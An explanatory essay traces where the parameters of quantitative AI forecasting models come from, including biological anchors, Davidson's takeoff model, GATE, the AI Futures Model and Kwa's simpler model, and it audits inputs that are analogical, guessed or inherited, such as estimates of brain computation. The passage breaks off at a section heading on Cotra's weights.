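# Hidden analogical inputs in quantitative AI forecasting models

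## How quantitative AI forecasts are built, and what an analogical input is

Quantitative AI forecasting uses explicit mathematical models to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how fast they will improve from there. The most widely used models date from 2020 onwards, and most come from philanthropic funders and small research organisations. A modeller combines numbers, such as the price of computer chips or the amount of computation that training requires, by multiplication and simulation to produce a date, a duration or a probability. Some of these numbers come from data about AI, while others come from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, from the history of evolution, or from records of past research, automation and economic growth.

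Almost all of these models use quantities of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and an AI system's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. (Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second.) The totals are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 5,000 times as much, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more.

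The result of a training run depends on its algorithms as well as the number of operations, and algorithms improve over time. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year, and call the product effective compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. The multiplication is an approximation because the efficiency of algorithms varies with the scale of the run. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, the same design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25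 FLOP.

### The one-line forecast

With these units, a forecast fits on one line. Let R be the compute requirement, meaning the effective compute that a developer would need to train an AI of the stated ability. Let E be the effective compute of the largest training run today, and g the number of orders of magnitude that E gains per year. Then:

years to wait = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E) / g

Alexander calls this step "simple division". In this example, the base year is 2026, so effective compute and raw compute are equal today, and E is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts recent growth in effective training compute at about tenfold a year, so g is 1. If the AI in question needs 5 × 10^30 FLOP, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and available compute meets the requirement four years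 after December 2026, at the end of 2030.

If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, the date slips by two years. The same error delays the date more when growth is slower. If effective compute grows only 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the forecasts of 2020 and 2023 (the observed rate was 10.7-fold), then g falls to 0.56, the wait becomes about seven years, and the hundredfold error in R delays the date by 3.6 years.

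Even E, which looks like the safe number of the three, needs some care. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including models that pushed the frontier of capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. If a model matches Grok 4 on a fifth of the compute, its algorithms are about five times as efficient, and its effective compute is no lower than Grok 4's. The lower FLOP figure is therefore not enough reason to start the forecast at least 0.7 orders of magnitude lower.

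Nobody knows R to within a factor of ten, so modellers usually enter a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value for each uncertain parameter from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller then sorts the results and reads off percentiles, such as the median, which has half the runs below it. Suppose the gap in the example could be anything from one to seven orders of magnitude, with every order of magnitude equally likely (a log-uniform prior, the form Forethought uses for its own parameters). With tenfold growth a year, the median wait is 4 years, the 10th percentile 1.6 years and the 90th percentile 6.4 years. Here the percentiles only restate the range the modeller entered, although they look like a finding.

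### The model families

In 1988, Hans Moravec used the computing power of the brain to predict human-level AI in 2010, and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar calculations around 2000. The modern version of this method is the biological anchors report, a draft of more than 200 pages that Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. It forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. A visual guide by Epoch AI divides the report's argument into two parts, the compute required to train such a system and the compute available. To estimate the requirement, Cotra asked how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She treated the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence, derived several estimates from brains, the genome and evolution, and combined them in a weighted mixture. To estimate availability, she projected trends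 in algorithmic efficiency, the price of compute and developers' willingness to spend. The forecast date is when AI labs can afford the training run. When Karnofsky explained the method for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the run would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement and made the growth rate depend on AI itself. In this model,

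effective compute of the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

so the growth rates of the three quantities add up. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the tasks in software research, in hardware research and in the wider economy. Software and chips then improve faster and a richer economy spends more on training, which raises effective compute again and automates more tasks. The main output is a duration: the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute that the full and the 20% level require, for which Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude.

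Davidson's answer changes a good deal as the model becomes more detailed. Simple division gives 8 years (4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year). Treating human investment more carefully lengthens this to about 12 years, and including automation then cuts it to about 5. The Monte Carlo simulation has a median of 3 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Davidson's median date for full cognitive ability was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's framework with the same requirement.

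Much of Davidson's model comes from growth economics. One component is semi-endogenous growth, in which research improves a technology but each improvement takes more effort than the last. Another is a production formula with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input or task can make up for a shortage of another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input or task holds back output. Other models start from the economy as a whole. *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, simulates output, consumption, investment, the division of compute between training and use, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Research makes chips and algorithms more efficient, the stock of computing resources grows, AI takes over more labour, and output rises. Adjustment costs slow this loop because building chip factories and power plants faster costs more. *GATE* bases its training requirement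 on the biological anchors method.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, bases its compute requirement on the past performance of AI systems. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the original version set the effective compute for this milestone by extrapolating the coding time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this horizon as the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. After the Automated Coder, the speed of progress in the model depends largely on research taste, an AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

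The authors have revised the model several times. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August revision added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. The simplest uplift forecast has the same structure as the one-line forecast. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and placed the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. In the November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor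 of 1.7. They kept only the simulated histories that matched this figure and now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.

### Measured, defined, guessed, borrowed

A parameter in one of these models can be a measured input, meaning someone estimated it from data on AI systems or AI development itself. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. That figure could be wrong, but next year's sales data will help researchers correct it.

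The 20% of tasks at which Davidson starts measuring is a definition, and Davidson calls the choice "fairly arbitrary." A few one-off successes such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, while by 50% the transformation might already be under way. Someone who prefers 10% is asking about a different period, not identifying a mistake in Davidson's model.

A bare guess answers a factual question without data or a comparison to support it. The early AI Futures Model required a value for the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland and colleagues concede that the value is unclear and that perhaps no finite value would be enough. One of them had wondered the previous December whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. They entered a number anyway because the simulation cannot run without one.

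An analogical input is a parameter value or formula that a modeller takes from a system other than AI because the two seem relevantly alike. For example, Cotra's model size starts from an estimate of the computation in a human brain. Karnofsky explains that Cotra then assumed a transformative model would be about ten times as large, to allow for digital brains being less efficient. The brain estimate may be wrong, and better neuroscience could help correct it. But even with a correct estimate, the model size could be wrong, because a trained network may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same work.

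Some inputs are hard to classify. The factor of ten in Cotra's model size is closer to a guess, applied to an estimate based on analogy. Her rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She slowed this rate to allow for the difficulty of transformative tasks. The input is measured, since image classifiers are AI, but she applied it to systems very different from those in the study. Astral Codex Ten holds this number most responsible for the forecast being too late, while the choice among Cotra's brain-based time horizons mattered much less. An analogical input is therefore not necessarily worse than a measured one. In 2020, no AI came near general human ability, and the brain was the only working example available.

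An analogical input can be a formula as well as a number. Economists developed semi-endogenous growth models to describe human researchers and ordinary industries. Applying such a model to AI research assumes that AI research resembles those cases, and the assumption remains even if a user changes every parameter.

### Why such inputs are hidden

The modellers are open about this. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress, and Davidson's report comes in four parts with a folder of supporting material. But the numbers reach readers without their sources. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can enter their own parameters for Davidson's model and watch the graphs change. The website uses the same kind of input box for a value based on chip prices as for one based on a brain.

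Simulation makes the source of an input harder to see. In Davidson's model, the effective FLOP gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's training runs to the full requirement, so the simulation cannot combine a low requirement with a large gap. According to Davidson, this constraint lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3 and the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. The model takes its requirement distribution from Cotra, who based it largely on brains and evolution. The reduction of roughly a year therefore depends on a biological estimate, even though takeoff speed is defined only in terms of tasks and years.

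An input can also go unnoticed because the modeller gave it a single fixed value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that Cotra had done this with core variables such as the halving time of compute prices. A fixed value adds nothing to the spread of the results, so readers can't tell from the percentiles that the forecast might depend on it.

For each forecast, it matters which outputs depend on analogical inputs, how strongly they do, and what the model can still produce without those inputs. In the one-line forecast, a user who removes a brain-based R still has g, the measured growth rate of effective compute, but no longer has a date. To get a date, the user must replace R with either evidence from AI systems or a probability distribution meant to express ignorance, which would still need a source for its lower and upper bounds.

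## Tracing each parameter to its source

To find out whether a forecast depends on something other than AI, an auditor follows each number back to the place where somebody first measured it. The modellers' own descriptions help only partly, because a value "from earlier work" may go back to a careful measurement or to another modeller's guess. The audit has six steps:

1. List every parameter and every formula, including the constants that users of the model cannot change.
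2. Follow each citation, through as many papers as it takes, to the first measurement or to the point where the citations stop.
3. Name the system that somebody measured, such as a brain, a chess program or the British economy.
4. State the similarity that justifies carrying the number over to AI.
5. Ask whether the modeller would have to change the number if the fact about the source system had turned out differently.
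6. Record the spread that the modeller put around the number, and compare it with the spread in the source.

The appendix to *GATE* is detailed enough to take a parameter through all six. One input is the adjustment timescale for capital, which governs how much of an investment an economy loses by building too quickly. Its default is one year. The appendix cites a 2005 study by Groth, which found values of roughly 1 to 3 in British data from 1970 to 2000. The assumed similarity is that an economy full of AI would face the same kind of friction when building factories as British firms did. If Groth had found 10, the default would presumably be higher, so it depends on the analogy. A second study cited in the appendix reports values between 0.1 and 10, but the range offered to users is only 0.5 to 2.

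### Kwa's two equations and eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much smaller model in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters in place of 33, and took Kwa about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

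S is the efficiency of AI algorithms and S′ the rate at which it grows. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets L / (1 − f) of their labour. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises as effective compute grows. Better algorithms raise effective compute, C × S, which raises f. Human researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and the algorithms improve faster. The exponent β counteracts this loop by making each improvement harder to find than the last.

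| Parameter | Value or range | Support that Kwa gives |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | None beyond the general remark below |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | David Rein, also of METR, would say 2.1 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | None beyond the general remark |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 | None beyond the general remark |
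| α + ζ, returns to all inputs | 0.8 to 1 | None beyond the general remark |
| β, rising difficulty | 0.3 to 1 | None beyond the general remark |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | None beyond the general remark |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly until 2058 | Epoch AI's estimates at first, the AI Futures Model's projection after 2030 |

The general remark is that the values are "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around."

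Compute has the clearest source. Its early growth rate extends a measured trend, although from 2030 the series follows other modellers' expectations. Researchers also measure the growth of S. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training algorithms improve tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. Kwa's figure of 5-fold a year is higher, and the note gives no calculation for it.

The value for today's automation fraction is a guess, but the fraction can be measured. If AI finishes a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), a rule known as Amdahl's law. Kwa's range therefore implies a speedup of between 1.33 and 2 times. Kwa proposes controlled trials, transcripts of coding sessions and questions to lab employees, any of which could narrow the range.

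In Kwa's model, v and today's f together determine a compute requirement, although no parameter has that name. The guess about v, the slope of a curve, therefore plays the role that the brain plays in the biological anchors report. If f starts at 0.375, the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation when effective compute has grown by a factor of e^(5.1/v). That factor is about 2,000 if 1/v is 1.5, 2 million if 1/v is in the middle of its range, and 2 billion if 1/v is 4.2. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that rate it would take 5.7 years from January 2026 to grow 2 million-fold. This is already close to Kwa's median of 2032, before accounting for the feedback loop, the rising difficulty of research or the slowdown in compute.

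The three exponents are harder to trace to a source. Forethought's model uses the same research equation in different notation, so its values can be compared with Kwa's. The exponent on labour, α, ranges from about 0.10 to 0.35 in Kwa's model and from 0.15 to 0.6 in Forethought's. Forethought's medians also imply a β of 0.25, which Kwa's simulation can never draw. Both sets of values are defensible, but the disagreement suggests that they don't come from a shared measurement. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v have the largest effect on the forecast date.

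Going by Kwa's explanations, none of the eight values comes from a brain or an older technology. The model's analogies are in its equations, so an auditor who looked only at the numbers would miss them. The first equation is a law of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in whole economies. The model also multiplies labour by compute using the Cobb–Douglas form, which economists devised for labour and capital in manufacturing.

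### How a number loses its source

One of the "other AI timelines models" is the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, states that only some of the model's parameter values have empirical grounding and "the rest are intuitive guesses." When one modeller adopts another's guess, it remains a guess, but a reader who sees similar values in the two models may take the second as confirmation of the first.

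The exponent for parallel research describes how much is lost when more researchers work at the same time. Forethought sets it at 0.6, so that twice as many researchers contribute about 1.5 times as much. The justification in the main text is that nine women can't make a baby in a month. In a footnote, the modellers concede that they know of no good evidence for 0.6 and refer readers to the website for Davidson's takeoff model, where the best-guess setting is 0.7. The choice of value matters because, according to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation by five years.

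It is also unclear what one would measure to replace it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can always do the same thing twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. In Trammell's view, models of technology have lacked a parameter for how well a large group can divide research and combine the results. An exponent that fits human laboratories may be too high or too low for a million copies of one AI.

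The original source of the compute requirement is easy to find, but it becomes less visible as later models reuse the number. Davidson reused Cotra's distribution, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* introduced the median of 10^35 FLOP by remarking that Bio Anchors had "already investigated" the matter. *GATE* also takes its default of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra, but there it is one setting among dozens in an economic simulation. The compute requirements in Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and *GATE* are within a couple of orders of magnitude of each other, and all three come from Cotra's report.

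### Cases that are hard to classify

The fifth step matters more for formulas than for numbers, because a formula can come from another field without depending on it. Kwa chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and because it matches the intuition that once AI does more than half of the work, each further unit of capability should automate a constant share of what remains. This argument doesn't rely on any other system, so Kwa would have no reason to change the curve if historians discovered that tractors had replaced horses along a differently shaped one. The logistic curve is therefore an assumption, though it would become an analogical input if a modeller used the tractors to defend it.

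The Cobb–Douglas form is an intermediate case, because it was borrowed from economics but is now debated on the basis of AI research. Eli Lifland avoided it in the AI Futures Model because it allows unlimited progress if compute grows without limit while labour stays the same, which he considers implausible. Kwa replies that infinite compute might allow enormous speed-ups, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so the choice hardly affects the results. Neither argument mentions factories. Modellers use Jones's law, by contrast, because it describes how research has behaved in the past, and a different economic history would have given them a different law.

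Many inputs come from data on AI, but on a different kind of AI from the one being forecast. These inputs can be called "transferred measurements." Forethought's estimate of the returns to research starts at 1.4, the figure for computer vision, and five adjustments raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. The AI Futures Model bases the speed at which AI's research taste improves on how quickly AIs moved through the human range on various other measures. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its compute requirement from scaling laws, the regularities by which language models' prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) correctly notes that, unlike biological anchors, this method needs no biological reference point. However, the method uses laws about predicting ordinary internet text to forecast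 AI that can do things like scientific research. That gap is smaller than the one between a brain and a computer, but an auditor should still record it.

Researchers' survey answers are data about AI development only in a weak sense. Forethought asked five researchers how much faster progress would become if a company could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. When the interviewers asked about each source of speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. Nobody has worked in such a company, so the respondents must have been extrapolating from human teams, and their answers bring that comparison into the model without the modeller writing it down. Even reports about the present need caution. The AI Futures modellers cite a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how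 much AI was helping them. It seems best to record such inputs as judgement, together with the number of people asked and the wording of the question.

Bounds and weights usually have no source. The weights on Cotra's anchors, for example, express how much she believed each one. Bounds can decide a headline result. Forethought gives the returns to research a log-uniform prior from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. Progress accelerates when the value is above 1, and 58% of the range lies above 1 on a log scale, which is the "~60%" chance of acceleration that Forethought reports. A factor of 1.5 on either side would have given 72% with the same median. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding automation levels off at 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. With any ceiling above 100%, AI eventually automates all coding. In Kwa's version, the curve only approaches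 100%, so full automation never happens.

Some data from outside AI involve no analogy. *GATE* starts from a gross world product of $110 trillion and a labour force of 3.6 billion people. Both are measurements of the world economy, which is what *GATE* models, so they count as measured inputs, unlike the British adjustment costs.

### Common mistakes in an audit

The most damaging mistake is to treat two parameters as independent when they have the same source. One of Forethought's several estimates of the initial speed-up comes from a formula that gives 15-fold. The formula uses the exponent of 0.6 for parallel research, as does a separate parameter that controls how sharply progress accelerates afterwards. With an exponent of 0.4, the speed-up estimate would fall to about 11-fold and the acceleration parameter would fall by a third. The simulation nevertheless draws the initial speed-up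 and the acceleration parameter independently.

Forethought's model uses an estimate of the brain's computation twice. It assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP of learning over 30 years, and this total helps determine how far AI software is from its limits. Forethought uses the brain estimate again in a footnote to show that a company could run a million human-equivalent AIs, enough to give each of 1,000 researchers roughly 30 copies at 30 times human speed. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as assumed, the room for improvement up to human efficiency shrinks from four orders of magnitude to three, and the company could run only 100,000 human-equivalent AIs. Both changes slow the intelligence explosion, so the effects of an error in the brain estimate would not cancel out.

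Parameters can share symbols without sharing evidence. Forethought's returns parameter and its parallel-labour parameter have two terms in common, but the modellers also draw these independently. They argue that the evidence bears directly on the returns, as the ratio between growth in software and growth in research effort, so a high draw for one should simply imply a higher β. This seems right. The AI Futures modellers thought a common cause was likely for the growth of coding ability and the growth of research taste, so they made the two rise and fall together in their simulations.

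Some extrapolations also involve no analogy. In December 2025 the AI Futures modellers noted that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is a bold extension of a short trend, but it carries nothing over from another system. The modellers do introduce an analogy when they raise the objection that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Their rule of thumb that a trend can be trusted for about as long as it has already lasted likewise concerns trends in general, so an auditor should list it separately from the revenue trend.

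Borrowed formulas are easiest to miss when the modeller has fitted their constants to data on AI or other software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity* estimates the constants of Jones's law, which comes from economics, in several fields of software. In four of them, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the only data point for output is an average growth rate over several years, and the measure of research effort is the number of authors on relevant papers. The paper notes that one data point cannot show whether a formula fits, so in these fields the data only set the law's constants and did not test the law. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the borrowing further by keeping the equation but counting only experimental compute as research effort, partly to simplify the model.

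A calibrated parameter can also depend on a borrowed one. *GATE* sets the share of tasks that AI already performs by adjusting it until the model reproduces today's spending on compute. During this adjustment, the elasticity of substitution stays fixed at a value taken from studies of whole economies. A different elasticity would have produced a different share from the same spending data.

### Inventory of the main inputs

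In the table, "inherited" means a modeller took the value from an earlier forecast, and "transferred" means the value comes from AI data in another domain.

| Input | Model | Source system | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Biological anchors | Human brain, times a guessed factor of ten | Analogical |
| Training computation, evolutionary estimates | Biological anchors | Natural selection, the genome | Analogical |
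| Weights on the anchors | Biological anchors | None | Guess |
| Algorithmic progress | Biological anchors | Image classifiers | Transferred |
| Compute requirement, 10^35 FLOP | Davidson | Brains and evolution, through Cotra | Analogical, inherited |
| Compute requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP | *GATE* | Brains and evolution, through Cotra | Analogical, inherited |
| Compute requirement from scaling laws | Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Language models predicting text | Transferred |
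| Effective FLOP gap | Davidson | Human ability, game-playing AI and judgement | Partly analogical |
| Substitution between tasks | *GATE* | Whole economies | Analogical |
| Capital adjustment timescale | *GATE* | British economy, 1970 to 2000 | Analogical |
| World output and labour force | *GATE* | World economy today | Measured |
| Law of research | Davidson, *GATE*, Forethought, Kwa | Technology in whole economies | Analogical formula |
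| Returns to research | Forethought | Computer vision, with five adjustments | Transferred |
| Exponent for parallel research | Forethought | None | Guess |
| Initial speed-up | Forethought | Researchers' opinions and a formula | Judgement |
| Distance to the limits of software | Forethought | Human learning, with guessed additions | Analogical |
| Compute for the Automated Coder | AI Futures Model, 2025 version | Coding time horizons, with a guessed threshold | Measured, extrapolated |
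| Growth of research taste | AI Futures Model | AI's progress through the human range elsewhere | Transferred |
| Automation today, and speed of automation | Kwa | None | Guess |
| Compute growth | Kwa | AI compute trends, then another model's projection | Measured, then inherited |

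## Brain computation as an estimate of what AI needs

In 1988, Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI in about 2010 because he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected the best supercomputers to reach that speed by then. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10^16, which he thought a $1,000 computer would reach in 2023. As Yudkowsky (2021) points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

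Both men knew that a fast computer also needs the right software, and argued that the software would come. But in machine learning, finding the software takes far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Cotra's 2020 report kept the brain as the starting point and added the computation needed for training.

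### How Carlsmith reached 10^15

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker that also employed Cotra. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send each other. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second. So between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. The result is 10^13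 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He gets the same range by allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second to compute when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. He expects this range to cover learning too, and slower chemical signals to add little to it.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec had done this with the retina, estimating that its detection of edges and motion needed 10^9 calculations per second. The retina does more than that, and neural networks that predict the firing of its cells use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP per second to process ten pictures a second. In his middle case, classifying images as well as a human in every respect would take 100 times as much, and the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's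 capacity, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He calls the two scaling numbers "very made-up."

| Method | Starting point | Whole brain, FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | Detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, newer retina models | Networks that predict retinal cells | 10^16 to 10^20 |
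| Functional, visual cortex | Image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | 20 watts and the least energy needed to erase a bit | Up to about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, AI Impacts | Signal traffic, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The physical limit applies to standard computer arithmetic, so it may not hold for the brain, which may work differently. Carlsmith did not vet the communication estimates.

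Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. His evidence can't establish the minimum computation required, because the brain is only one example of a system that performs these tasks, and another might need less.

Not everyone accepts the range. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, put the figure at 10^21 and concluded that the brain's algorithms would stay out of reach this century, according to *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*. Carlsmith mentions a detailed model of a single neuron that could also imply about 10^21. He warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

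### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's simplest use of the brain figure multiplies it by the time a person takes to grow up:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

She gave this total in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. If developers could write down a baby's learning algorithm, they could train an adult-level system with only a few times the compute used to train GPT-3.

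Cotra thought this was much too low, and her final median for the hypothesis is about 10^28, or about 10,000 times the biological result. (Epoch AI's guide gives the unadjusted figure as about 10^27, but brain speed multiplied by seconds gives 10^24.) She raised the estimate partly because human inventions usually perform worse than their natural counterparts, and partly because the unadjusted figure implies a substantial chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would already have transformed the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) adds that evolution has already built assumptions about the world into the structure of a baby's brain.

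These are reasonable arguments for a higher number, but none of them yields a factor of 10,000 in particular, so that factor in the median comes from judgement.

### The neural-network anchors

The three hypotheses that together receive most of the weight use the brain to set the size of the AI, and data on AI to estimate how much computation training would take. The calculation has five steps.

**Brain speed.** Cotra starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second.

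**Model speed.** Cotra multiplies the brain estimate by ten, to get 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The factor of ten combines two opposing guesses. A transformative AI could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might save one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. To support the second guess, she compares cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. The result of such a comparison depends on what one measures, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make.

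Existing neural networks use roughly 10 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), so the model would have about 10^15 parameters, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3.

Cotra used a scaling law, fitted to past machine learning projects, to estimate how many data points are needed to train that many parameters. Astral Codex Ten's rounded version of the calculation gives about 10^14.

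**Horizon length.** The last number is how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. A language model finds out after each word, while a StarCraft player may have to wait until the end of a ten-minute game. A student can spend an hour on a maths problem before looking up the answer. Then:

training compute = 10^16 × 10^14 × horizon in subjective seconds = 10^30 × horizon

Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds and divided them into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude. The midpoint of the middle range is about nine hours, which gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median that Epoch AI reports. Astral Codex Ten gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 for the three ranges, which are lower than the medians because they correspond to the shortest horizon in each range.

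The horizon is a guess because nobody knows how far important work can be broken into short pieces. An AI that learns to write a good next sentence might be able to write a whole essay without training on whole essays. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and that some thought Cotra's horizons too long. She considered long horizons because the horizons used in AI had been growing. In 2015, systems that played Atari games were set up to maximize reward over roughly the next 7 seconds, and by 2020 the figure for StarCraft and Dota was 5 to 10 minutes. She expected the trend to continue with harder real-world tasks.

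| Link | Value | Used in | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain speed | 10^15 FLOP per second | Both chains | Analogical |
| Time to adulthood | 10^9 seconds | Lifetime | Analogical |
| Upward adjustment | About 10,000 | Lifetime | Guess |
| Model speed relative to the brain | 10 | Neural network | Guess, supported by analogies |
| FLOP per parameter | 10 | Neural network | Measured |
| Data points needed | 10^14 | Neural network | Measured, then extrapolated to models 10,000 times larger than GPT-3 |
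| Horizon length | 1 to 10^9 subjective seconds | Neural network | Guess |

Cotra told Filan that brain speed was the most important parameter to get right, with the horizon second. According to Epoch AI's guide, the horizon is the largest source of uncertainty. Both can be true because brain speed affects every hypothesis, while the horizon has the wider range. Their effects differ less than the table suggests. In the neural-network chain, a faster brain means more computation per data point and more parameters, which need more data. If data grew in proportion to parameters, a tenfold error in brain speed would change the computation required a hundredfold. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for brain speed could therefore become a range of up to eight in the computation required, compared with nine for the horizon.

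### The weights

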